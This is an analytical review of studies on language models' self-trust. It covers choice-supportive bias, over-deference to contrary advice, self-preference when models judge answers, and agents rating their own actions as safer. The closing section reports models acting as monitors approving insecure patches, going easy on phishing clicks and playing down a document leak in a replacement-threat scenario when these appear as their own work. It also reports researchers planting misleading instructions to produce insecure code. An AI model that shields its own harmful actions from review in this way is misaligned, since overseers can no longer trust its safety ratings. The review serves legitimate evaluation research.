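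The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues adapted memory and evaluation tasks from human studies for 19 models and found that models can favour their first choices in these tasks too. Keeping a visible answer letter is a narrower behaviour and could have more ordinary explanations.

One possible explanation is that Gemma just repeated the visible letter without looking at the question again. To test this, the researchers asked which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task the model always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when its real answer was visible, so it was not just copying. It still kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time, though the adviser supported the wrong number in a third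 of the trials.

This result also limits what a choice-supportive bias could explain, because Gemma usually rejected the wrong answer although it had been told the answer was its own. If leniency toward its own answers makes a model miss errors, that should happen mainly where the model is unsure, as Gemma often was about latitudes.

Models might instead keep a visible answer because they rely more on the prompt than on the geography they learnt in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 city–latitude pairs in the prompt, so that it contained both the evidence and the visible answer. Gemma still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

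### The same answer under another model's name

In the authorship control, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another LLM "of similar size". The 19-point effect disappeared, and Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of cases when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference.

This is among the most direct evidence for self-trust. The wording "you can see above" suggests that the answer stayed in the assistant turn. If so, its position cannot explain the result. A knowledge gap or correlated errors cannot explain it either, because the questions and the model's knowledge of them were the same. Of the explanations listed at the start, only self-trust predicts that the model will treat the same text differently when it is attributed to a different author.

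Gemma gave weight to its own first answer but ignored the other model's, which is also hard to justify as good reasoning. A model's first answer comes from the same knowledge it is about to use again, so seeing it should add little. It may add something, because Gemma gave a different answer about one time in eight when it started afresh. The other model's answer could have been more informative, because it is new evidence if that model does better than chance.

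But besides changing the name, the prompt described the other LLM's accuracy as "unknown", while the original prompt didn't mention Gemma's own accuracy. The adviser's accuracy was given as an exact percentage. A model might sensibly ignore an answer of unknown accuracy when another has a stated accuracy, regardless of who wrote them. A fairer control would have described Gemma's own accuracy as unknown too, or given both sources the same figure.

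Other experiments that name an author do not show the same pattern. In Ni's test, Qwen3.5-27B resisted advice about equally whether its earlier reasoning appeared as its own or as another participant's, and stated authorship has only a weak effect when agents rate their own actions. The nearest comparison gave the opposite result. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, had copies of the same model answer a question, read one other copy's response and answer again. The prompt labelled the responses as the model's own or a peer's, or left the labels out. When two copies disagreed, the researchers counted how often a model moved to the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy). Their measure of bias is the effect of the labels on the difference:

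identity bias = (conformity − obstinacy) with labels − (conformity − obstinacy) without labels

A positive value means that the labels pushed the model towards its peer's answer, which happened in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On medical questions, Qwen2.5-32B kept its own answer 48.8% of the time without labels, but only 19.2% of the time when labels showed which answer was its own. It moved to the peer's answer 51.2% of the time without labels and 80.0% with them. On school mathematics, the labels pushed Mistral-7B towards its own answer, with a bias of −0.145.

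The two studies may not contradict each other. Choi and colleagues added both labels at once, so the "peer" label alone may have drawn the models toward the peer's answer. Their models also read whole responses instead of single letters, and did so in a debate, a format that invites reconsideration. Still, if models generally favoured text marked as their own, they should have done so in a debate, and they mostly did not.

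### Contrary advice against a Bayesian standard

The second main finding of Kumaran and colleagues is that models give too much weight to contrary advice. They measured this excess by comparing Gemma with an ideal observer that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model has confidence 0.8 in B, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses A. If B is right, the adviser had a 0.3 chance of choosing A. If A is right, it had a 0.7 chance. The confidence left in B should be

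P(B | adviser chooses A) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

The model should keep B when the adviser disagrees, but its confidence should fall from 0.80 to about 0.63. If the adviser had also chosen B, the model's confidence should have risen to about 0.90. A confident model should change its confidence more after contrary advice than after supporting advice, so a difference between the two changes is not in itself a bias. Bias has to be measured by comparing each change with the ideal one.

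When the first answer was hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence an average of 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice 1.10 times. If the average of 2.58 held in the example, confidence in B would fall to about 0.37, and the model would switch to A when it should have stayed with B.

The points at which Gemma switched answers are easier to interpret. With two options, Bayes' rule implies that a model should switch when the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its own answer.

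| Adviser's stated accuracy | An ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma switched more often than not if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Although the prompt stated that 50% accuracy was chance, Gemma followed an adviser with 50% accuracy more often than not unless its own confidence was above 0.77. Above that level, its willingness to switch dropped sharply. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs* (2026), which put models through several rounds of persuasion, found a similar link to confidence. Models rated their confidence from 0 to 5, and those that started lower were more likely to give in.

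The Bayesian standard has two problems. It treats the adviser as an independent source, but according to the prompt, the adviser was trained on "exactly the same dataset", and the right response depends on how often it and Gemma make the same mistakes. Also, when the first answer is hidden, Gemma can see only the adviser's answer. It may have been following whichever answer was visible, much as it stuck to its own when it could see that. However, the researchers found that contrary advice still had twice the ideal effect when the first answer was visible, after they subtracted the average boost from seeing that answer. That correction assumes that the two effects are additive.

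The source of a contrary answer may not matter much. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) gave models the same wrong draft under different labels, on questions they could answer correctly alone. GPT-4o-mini switched to a wrong answer in 26.6% of cases when the draft came from a "teammate", 25.0% when it came from an "unverified tool" and 28.1% when it had no label. Without a draft, the figure was 1.6%. The 64 questions were too few to rule out a modest effect of the label, but the draft itself clearly caused most of the errors.

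Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential, a tendency known as sycophancy. They doubt that sycophancy is the whole explanation, because it should also have led the models to give too much weight to supporting advice.

### Stubborn when left alone, yielding when challenged

The same two tendencies appeared in three other models. The original questions were too easy for GPT-4o and o1-preview, so these two models chose between latitudes only 6.25% apart.

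| Model | Drop in changes when the first answer was visible | Changes after contrary advice, answer hidden | Changes after contrary advice, answer visible | Effect of contrary advice relative to the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% | no access to logits |

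A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answers more often after supporting advice than after contrary advice, and the researchers concluded that it could not follow advice in this set-up.

GPT-4o shows the contrast most clearly. When it could see its answer and the advice was neutral, it changed 0.7% of its answers. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8%. Taken alone, the first figure would suggest that GPT-4o trusts its own output far too much, and the second that it hardly trusts it at all.

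Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out. Gemma 3 27B was overconfident by 0.14 when it saw its answer with neutral advice, and underconfident by 0.34 when its answer was hidden and the advice was contrary. When it saw its answer with contrary advice, its average confidence was within 0.01 of the ideal, so testing only that condition would have missed both errors.

So "over-trusts its own output" at best describes how these models behave when nobody disagrees, which is common in self-review, where the model sees only its own work. A critic makes the models less likely to stick to their answers, but they respond so strongly that a mistaken critic will lead them to abandon correct ones. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing an answer is sometimes justified, since the challenger may have found a real flaw. The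 Bayesian comparison is useful because it separates reasonable changes from excessive ones, which a count of reversals cannot do.

The pattern also appears outside latitude questions. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option factual questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether its earlier answer was visible. Showing Gemma its earlier answer added about 1.35 to the log-odds, enough to raise a confidence of 0.50 to 0.79. The same statistical model also closely fitted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics questions.

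Opposition does not always make models back down, however. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models, which privately rated their chances of winning after each of three rounds. Only one side can win, so when both expect to, at least one is overconfident. Debaters have a position to defend, unlike models that are asked to reconsider an answer, and being asked may be part of what makes models yield.

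### Trust or consistency

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the choice-supportive bias to a "drive for self-consistency", which is not quite the same as trust. A model that trusts its answer judges it more likely to be right, but a model could also repeat an answer only because speakers usually repeat themselves. In ordinary text, if someone writes "My answer is b" and later "My final answer is", the next word is likely to be "b". This is less likely if someone else gave the first answer. Next-token prediction could therefore produce both the bias and its disappearance in the control without the model judging who is more reliable.

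The confidence scores cannot settle this because they come from the probability of the next letter. A rise from 0.75 to 0.95 could mean that the model rates "b" as more likely to be correct, or only that it is more likely to write "b". The scores were calibrated against accuracy on first answers, when the model had no earlier answer to be consistent with.

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. The models later saw the answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, ratings on a verbal scale separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.65. The same ratings were better at predicting whether the model would stand by its answer, with an AUROC typically 0.13 higher. Calibrated output probabilities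 did not have this consistent gap. Ratings from four reasoning models also followed the later decision more closely than correctness.

The rating prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes the answer as one "you previously provided". If telling a model that the answer is its own matters as much as it did for Gemma, ratings collected this way already include some of the boost.

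These results may also not extend from single-letter answers to a page of code or a mathematical proof. A letter gives the model no reasoning to re-read and no style to recognise, so the only signs of authorship were the phrase "your original answer" and the answer's placement in the assistant turn. Longer work offers more cues to authorship, but also more places where an error could become obvious. The models tested are now old, and the control on authorship used only Gemma 3 12B. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) examines how newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, respond when a follow-up message disputes their answers, but it does not test whether they would treat the same answer differently if it were attributed to another model.

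## Models judging their own answers against others'

Developers often use a language model to decide which of two answers is better, because having people do it is slow and expensive. In pairwise judging, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks one. Many judges tend to favor either the first or the second answer because of its position, so researchers usually run each comparison twice, once in each order, and combine the verdicts. If the judge wrote one of the answers, it may favor that answer, a tendency called self-preference.

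This set-up removes two cues present in the earlier experiments by putting both answers in the user turn and not naming their authors. If a judge still favours its own answer, the reason must lie in the text. The judge may recognise its own style, but its answer may also be better.

### Recognising one's own text

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) argued in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, a small open model, summarised news articles from the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of another model or a person, choosing the better summary in one test and the one it had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while Llama 2 could tell its summaries apart only from human ones.

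All three models tended to prefer their own summaries, which proves little by itself because those summaries may have been better. But for each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 100%. If GPT-4 preferred its own summary to GPT-3.5's on 70% of articles and GPT-3.5 agreed every time, GPT-3.5 would prefer its own on the other 30%. A total above 100% means that on some articles each model preferred its own summary, and they can't both have been right. Random guessing would also give a total of 100% on average, so noise alone doesn't explain the result.

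To test whether recognition causes the preference, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to identify their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both models were more than 90% accurate, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly in line with their accuracy. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, showed the same relationship between accuracy and preference. The researchers took this as evidence that fine-tuning had not distorted the relationship. But fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, which could have moved both scores away from 50% together.

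Another test came closer to isolating the effect of the stated author. The researchers labelled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary was labelled as its own. Swapping the labels made no clear difference for either model on CNN/DailyMail, or for Llama 2 on either dataset.

Panickssery and colleagues acknowledged that they had not proved causation and had no independent measure of which summaries were better. Swapping the order of the summaries also reversed the judges' preferences in 25% of cases for GPT-4, 58% for GPT-3.5 and 89% for Llama 2.

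### Preferring predictable text

A judge could favour its own text without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. They measured predictability by perplexity. For an answer *y* of *n* tokens to a prompt *x*, this is

perplexity = P(*y* | *x*)^(−1/*n*)

where P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the judge itself would give the answer. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it.

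The researchers first measured self-preference in eight models against human votes from Chatbot Arena, a dataset of 33,000 conversations in which people compared answers from two models. Their measure was

bias = P(judge picks its own answer | people preferred it) − P(judge picks the other answer | people preferred that one)

GPT-4 had the highest bias score of the eight models. It agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one, and the difference gives a score of 0.52. Three of the models had negative scores.

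In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. Both models gave a list, but GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer and GPT-4 preferred its own. They differed in taste, and GPT-4 did not miss an error. The 0.52 may also be too high. People had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, and if some of the other 278 votes were careless, even an unbiased judge would have disagreed with those votes.

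Wataoka and colleagues then compared the judges' choices with perplexity. Four of six open models favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At the same difference in perplexity, these four chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers. This supports predictability over recognition as the explanation for the bias. However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so they did not test this explanation on the model with the largest bias.

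If the predictability account is right, the self-trust explanation is partly wrong, because the judge is lenient towards text it finds predictable, whether or not it wrote that text. The practical effect may be similar when a model reviews its own work, since it nearly always finds that work predictable.

### When the right answer is known

It is hard to tell when a judge is wrong to prefer its own summary or chat response. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU, and the programming tasks in MBPP+. Eleven judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven opponents, and could declare a tie.

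Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. In the MATH500 comparisons where exactly one answer was right, 97.3% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answer were correct, compared with 51.8% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 across the three datasets.

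A judge's preference for its own answer is harmful when that answer is wrong and its opponent's is right. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 86% of these cases, compared with 33% for Llama-3.2-3B. On MMLU, the figures were 74% and 30%. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but on mathematics and factual questions they were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

The 86% probably rests on few cases, since a later repeat of the experiment lists only 20 wrong answers for this judge. It is also an unweighted average over the seven opponents, so an opponent with few cases counts as much as one with many. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five opponents, but only 53.3% of the time against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. Those two were the hardest for it to beat, so they probably supplied most of the cases.

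Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) takes its gold judgments from the majority vote of a panel of three models that are not being compared (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). If a judge prefers its own answers more often than the panel does, the paper counts the difference as bias. Pairs of panel members agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.68 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). But the panel may have its own biases, such as a shared preference for certain styles.

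A judge's overall bias depends on how it votes when it is right as well as when it is wrong. Let *w* be the share of comparisons that its answer deserves to win, *r* the share of votes it gives itself when it deserves to win, and *h* the share it gives itself when it deserves to lose. Then

bias = (1 − *w*) × *h* − *w* × (1 − *r*)

Suppose a judge's own answer should win 80% of comparisons, and the judge votes for it in 90% of those and 60% of the rest. Its bias is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.04, so it votes for its own answer only four percentage points more often than it should. Yet it still picks its own answer in 60% of the comparisons where it should pick the other one. The overall bias can therefore hide the cases that matter for detecting errors, which *h* measures directly.

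### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* and argue that *h* is not a good measure of self-preference either. It is an error rate on questions the judge has already got wrong, so it includes evaluator noise. A judge that guesses between two answers picks its own half the time, which would look like a 50% rate of harmful self-preference.

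Their control, which they call the evaluator quality baseline, measures how the judge handles the same question when neither answer is its own:

1. Take a question that the judge got wrong and its opponent got right. Show the judge both answers and record the probability that it votes for its own.
2. Find another model that also got the question wrong. Put that model's answer in place of the judge's, keep the opponent's right answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for the substitute. If several models got the question wrong, average the results.
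3. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the difference over all such questions.

In symbols, the difference for a question *x* is

Δ*s*(*x*) = *s*(*x*, own wrong answer, right answer) − *s*(*x*, other wrong answer, right answer)

where *s* is the probability of a vote for the first answer listed. For open-ended tasks, "wrong" means that the panel preferred the opponent's answer. A statistical test then checks whether the average difference is above zero.

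On the reading-comprehension test QuALITY, for example, Meta's open model Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%. When other models' wrong answers replaced them, the average fell by only 6.5 percentage points, to 28.8%. More than four-fifths of the apparent self-preference therefore remained even when the model was not judging its own answers.

The table compares this case with six others. The middle column is the first column minus the excess.

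| Judge and dataset | Vote for its own wrong answer | Vote for other models' wrong answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, QuALITY | 35.3% | 28.8% | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuALITY | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
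| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The uncorrected figure is a poor guide to which models favour themselves. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama 4 Scout had similar uncorrected figures on QuALITY, but Llama-3.1-8B was more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than for its own. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow open-ended instructions, Qwen2.5-0.5B gave almost exactly even odds whoever had written the worse answer, as a judge would if it were guessing. Gemma 2 9B had a lower uncorrected figure than Qwen2.5-0.5B, but more than half of it remained after correction.

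The control does not fully account for the most striking case in Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. The starting figure is 54.1% in Roytburg and colleagues, compared with 86% in Chen and colleagues, at least partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities instead of counting verdicts. After the control, an excess of 20 points remains, which is statistically significant despite the small sample.

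### How much self-preference remains

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, with 16 models and nine datasets. They describe their headline figure, 89.6%, in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they write that about half of the earlier findings remain significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which suggests that most of the measured bias remains after the control. In the introduction, they write that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, which would mean that the control removes most of it.

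The results fit the introduction better. Self-preference falls by an average of 93.5% across all 54 combinations of judge and dataset, or 89.6% without the four that use news summaries. But the average is not the share of self-preference that noise explains, because the fall exceeds 100% whenever a judge favours other models' wrong answers over its own. It reached 167% for Llama-3.2-3B on MMLU. Such cases raise the average, which obscures the judges whose self-preference largely remains.

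In 28 of the 54 combinations, the judge favoured its own wrong answers by a statistically significant margin, which ranged from 1.0 to 23.3 points and averaged about 10. In 21, the margin was zero or negative, and in the other five it was positive but not significant. If no judge had any self-preference, chance alone would produce about three significant results. Self-preference therefore seems to be real in many judges, but much smaller than in the uncorrected figures.

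Some of the apparent self-preference that disappears under the control comes from consistent verdicts rather than random ones. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its own wrong answers on MATH500 with right ones from Mistral-7B, it gave its own an average probability of 99.6%, but it also gave other models' wrong answers 94.7%. It consistently rejected Mistral-7B's right answers, whoever had written the alternative. Its own authorship therefore explains at most five points, and the control does not show whether the rest came from style, a shared misconception or something else.

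The control may also remove some of the bias that Wataoka and colleagues describe. If a judge favours predictable text and the substitute is as predictable as the judge's own answer, both will benefit equally, and the subtraction will cancel the effect.

Roytburg and colleagues also measured the judges' uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when a vote is evenly split and zero when it is certain. Judges that were uncertain about their own wrong answers were also uncertain about other models' wrong answers (correlation 0.85). This fits the idea that hard questions produce uncertain verdicts, but it is weak evidence against self-preference, because entropy doesn't show which answer a judge favours. A 70% chance of voting for an answer has the same entropy as a 30% chance.

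### What the substitution leaves open

The substitute answer only has to lose to the same opponent, so it may be much better or worse than the answer it replaces, even when both are wrong. This matters most for the news summaries, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 seem to prefer other models' worse summaries to their own by 18 to 23 points. The substitutes for GPT-4's summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, and GPT-4 may have chosen them more often because they were better. The repeat therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original finding by Panickssery and colleagues.

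Correlated errors can also produce a positive excess. If a judge wrongly answers C to a multiple-choice question and makes the same mistake when judging, it picks its own earlier answer over the right one. If the substitute answer is B, that mistake gives the judge no reason to pick it over the right answer, so the result looks like self-preference.

Roytburg and colleagues checked for this on MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ by keeping only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge. Eight of the 11 judges then showed no average excess. The other three, all large models, still favoured their own version of the mistake: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. Each figure is more than three times its standard error.

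This is the strongest evidence for self-preference in these experiments, because agreement with the conclusion can no longer explain why the judge prefers its own answer. But the two texts still differ in wording and reasoning, and the judge's own text is probably more predictable to it. To separate recognition from predictability, an experiment would have to keep the text fixed and change only its apparent author, as experiments on agents' ratings of their own actions do.

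### Reasoning before the verdict

In the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, the judge gave only a one-letter verdict. They also tested judges that wrote out their reasoning first (chain-of-thought). On MATH500, chain-of-thought cut the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B chose its own wrong answer over a right one from 56.9% to 19.3%, and the rate for Qwen2.5-32B from 71.0% to 56.2%.

Longer reasoning lowered the rate further in most cases. This test used models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output. The one based on Qwen2.5-32B chose its own wrong answer 34.6% of the time on MATH500. On MBPP+ it did so 5.4% of the time, compared with 30.1% for the ordinary model with short reasoning. The difference was much smaller on MMLU, where the rates were 55.9% and 57.1%. The fine-tuned and ordinary versions are different models, and each judged its own answers, so longer reasoning may not be the only cause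 of the improvement. The tests also left out Qwen2.5-72B, the judge with the 86% rate.

Reasoning could lower these rates just by making the judge more accurate. Suppose a judge without reasoning votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 40% of the time. If reasoning lowers these figures to 20% and 10%, the judge makes far fewer mistakes but still favors its own wrong answers by 10 percentage points.

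Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the chain-of-thought test with their control, using five judges on three datasets. They concluded that the evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference was limited and inconsistent, and reported increases for Qwen models and on MMLU. Their results favour reasoning more than this conclusion suggests. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 combinations, including all five on MMLU. For Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, it fell from 23.3 points to 9.7. The increase on MMLU was in the uncorrected rate, which rose for four of the five judges.

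The main exceptions were on MATH500, where the excess rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points for Qwen2.5-14B and from 9.4 to 18.9 for Qwen2.5-7B. Seven of the 15 combinations still had a significant excess with reasoning. The comparison is only rough because the two sets of results cover very different numbers of cases. For Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, there were 70 without reasoning and 785 with it. Reasoning clearly helped judges reject their own wrong answers in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. It probably also reduces judges' preference for their own answers in many cases, but not reliably.

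### Self-bias over repeated revisions

Wenda Xu and colleagues also found in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) that models overrated their own refined text more with each round of revision. If the bias grows this way, a model that keeps reviewing its own work could rate it higher and higher without improving it.

This study used individual scores rather than pairwise choices. Wataoka and colleagues note that work of this kind often relied on automatic measures such as BLEURT, which compares a text with a reference text. A gap between a model's score and such a measure shows that the model overrates the text, but not that it would rate the same text lower if another model had written it.

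It is unclear whether the finding would hold under the substitution test, and Roytburg and colleagues did not include it among the four experiments they repeated. The growth over rounds could plausibly have a cause other than authorship. If the model wrongly rates longer answers as better, each revision will lengthen the text and raise its score, whether or not the text improves. The same would happen if the model gave feedback on another model's drafts, because the revisions would still follow its mistaken standard.

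A fair test would have one model guide revisions of its own drafts and of another model's drafts of similar quality, scoring both after every round. If the overrating grew equally for both, the cause would be optimising a text for a flawed judge. If self-trust were the cause, the overrating would grow faster for the model's own drafts.

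## Agents rating the risk and correctness of their own actions

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by editing code or sending email. When an agent reviews its own action, it usually has no second answer to compare it with, so it gives a single rating or decides whether to go ahead. Researchers can then keep the action word for word the same and change only how the conversation presents it.

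In *Self-Attribution Bias* (March 2026), Dipika Khullar, Jack Hopkins, Rowan Wang and Fabien Roger studied how models rate the risk and correctness of their own actions. Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. An earlier workshop version, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

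### Three presentations of one action

The experiments used three formats:

- fresh context: the action appears in the user turn of a new conversation, normally without a named author
- same turn: the model produces the action and rates it within one response
- previous turn: the action appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks the model to rate it

The researchers also varied the action's actual source, which was the model rating it, another model or a person. They say they used ten models but list eleven, all released by Anthropic, Google or OpenAI in 2025 or earlier.

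In the code correctness task, models wrote patches for real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark and rated each patch from 0 to 10. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked. In the code risk task, the researchers planted misleading instructions to get models to write insecure patches, and kept only the cases where this succeeded. The models rated the risk of these patches and decided whether to approve them.

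There were also two computer-use tasks. The first had 200 off-policy scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. In the second, an email assistant threatened with replacement could leak confidential documents.

### Higher ratings for wrong code

Correctness ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. If we ignore ties, a failing patch was rated above a working one in about 1 pair in 100 in a fresh context, compared with 8 and 11 in the other two formats.

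The text and the figure caption differ on which model gave the ratings. According to the caption, GPT-5 wrote all the code and rated it in the on-policy condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated it in the off-policy condition. The text names Sonnet 4 as the monitor in both. It also gives the value 0.99 both for on-policy patches in a fresh context and for off-policy patches in the other two formats. The most consistent reading is that GPT-5 scored 0.99 on its own code in a fresh context, and 0.92 and 0.89 when the code was presented as its own work. Sonnet 4 would then have scored 0.99 on the same code even when it appeared in Sonnet 4's own turn.

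AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Some of this difference may come from the scale, since a working patch rated 9 has little room to rise. Whatever the cause, the uneven rise is more harmful than a uniform one, because a developer could offset a uniform rise by raising the approval threshold, but no threshold can restore the lost separation between failing and working patches.

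A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose the ratings of working and failing patches each follow a bell curve with the same spread σ. Then

AUROC = Φ((μ_working − μ_failing) / (σ√2))

where each μ is an average rating and Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The last two columns of the table follow from this assumption and are not measurements.

| Format | Measured AUROC | Distance between the averages | Failing patches approved if the threshold approves 95% of working ones |
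|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 3.3σ | 5% |
| Previous turn | 0.92 | 2.0σ | 37% |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 1.7σ | 46% |

An AUROC of 0.89 sounds respectable, but under these assumptions a reviewer with that score would approve nearly half of the failing patches.

The value of 0.99 may not hold for code by other models. In the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, Gabriel Wu, who works on training models to confess misbehaviour, noticed that almost all the other models gave GPT-5's patches a lower average score than those written by GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. GPT-5 presumably wrote more working patches, so judges that could separate good patches from bad almost perfectly should have given it the higher average. Wu wondered whether the ratings carried much information.

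### Approvals and reversals

In one code risk setting, where every patch was insecure and every approval was therefore a mistake, models were five times as likely to approve a patch when it appeared as their own work. The ratio does not show how common these mistakes were, since a fivefold increase could mean a rise from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

Some individual ratings reversed completely. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were infrequent, but they were five to ten times as common as reversals in the opposite direction. Chance could explain some of this imbalance, because dangerous actions usually get high risk ratings, which random changes would tend to lower.

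The question also differed slightly between the computer-use formats. In a fresh context, models judged an action that might happen, while in the other formats they judged one that had apparently already happened. They might have rated the risk lower in those formats partly because nothing bad had followed yet. However, some models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or replaced it with a safer one. Khullar and colleagues excluded these cases, which probably removed some of the least lenient responses.

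Varying how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do on the code risk task did not consistently change the bias. The bias sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, possibly because the exchange as a whole was then less on-policy. This test covered only one model and one task.

### Why "you wrote this" has so little effect

Telling models that they had written a patch made little difference to their ratings, though it should have raised them if models go easy on work they believe to be theirs. The researchers showed models insecure patches in a fresh context and told them that they had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about the author. For any one model, the average ratings were typically within 0.5 points of each other on the ten-point scale. Putting a patch that the model had really written into its own turn had a much larger effect.

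In the coding tasks, models showed little leniency towards patches they had written when the patches appeared in a fresh context instead of their own turn. For most pairs of models, they also showed little leniency towards a patch in their own turn when the other model had written it.

| Who wrote the patch | Fresh context | The rater's own earlier turn |
|---|---|---|
| The rater | Little or no leniency | Strong leniency |
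| Another model | Baseline for comparison | Weak or no leniency for most pairs |

Comparing raters in this way requires some care, because one model may be stricter than another or write riskier code. Wu proposed a check that cancels out both differences. If S(A, B) is the average suspicion that model A assigns to model B's actions, then for two models M and N

self-leniency = ½[S(M, N) + S(N, M)] − ½[S(M, M) + S(N, N)]

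Suppose M adds two points to every suspicion score because it is strict, and N's actions deserve one point more than M's. If S(M, N) is M's score for N's actions, the scores might be S(M, M) = 5, S(M, N) = 6, S(N, M) = 3 and S(N, N) = 4. The models' scores for their own actions and for each other's both average 4.5, so the measured self-leniency is zero, which is correct because neither model favors itself. After seeing the researchers' plots for the previous-turn format, Wu concluded that models go easier on themselves.

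According to the appendix, raters in the cross-model experiments were told that a different model had produced the work. If so, the stated author changed along with the real one, which complicates the comparison between models.

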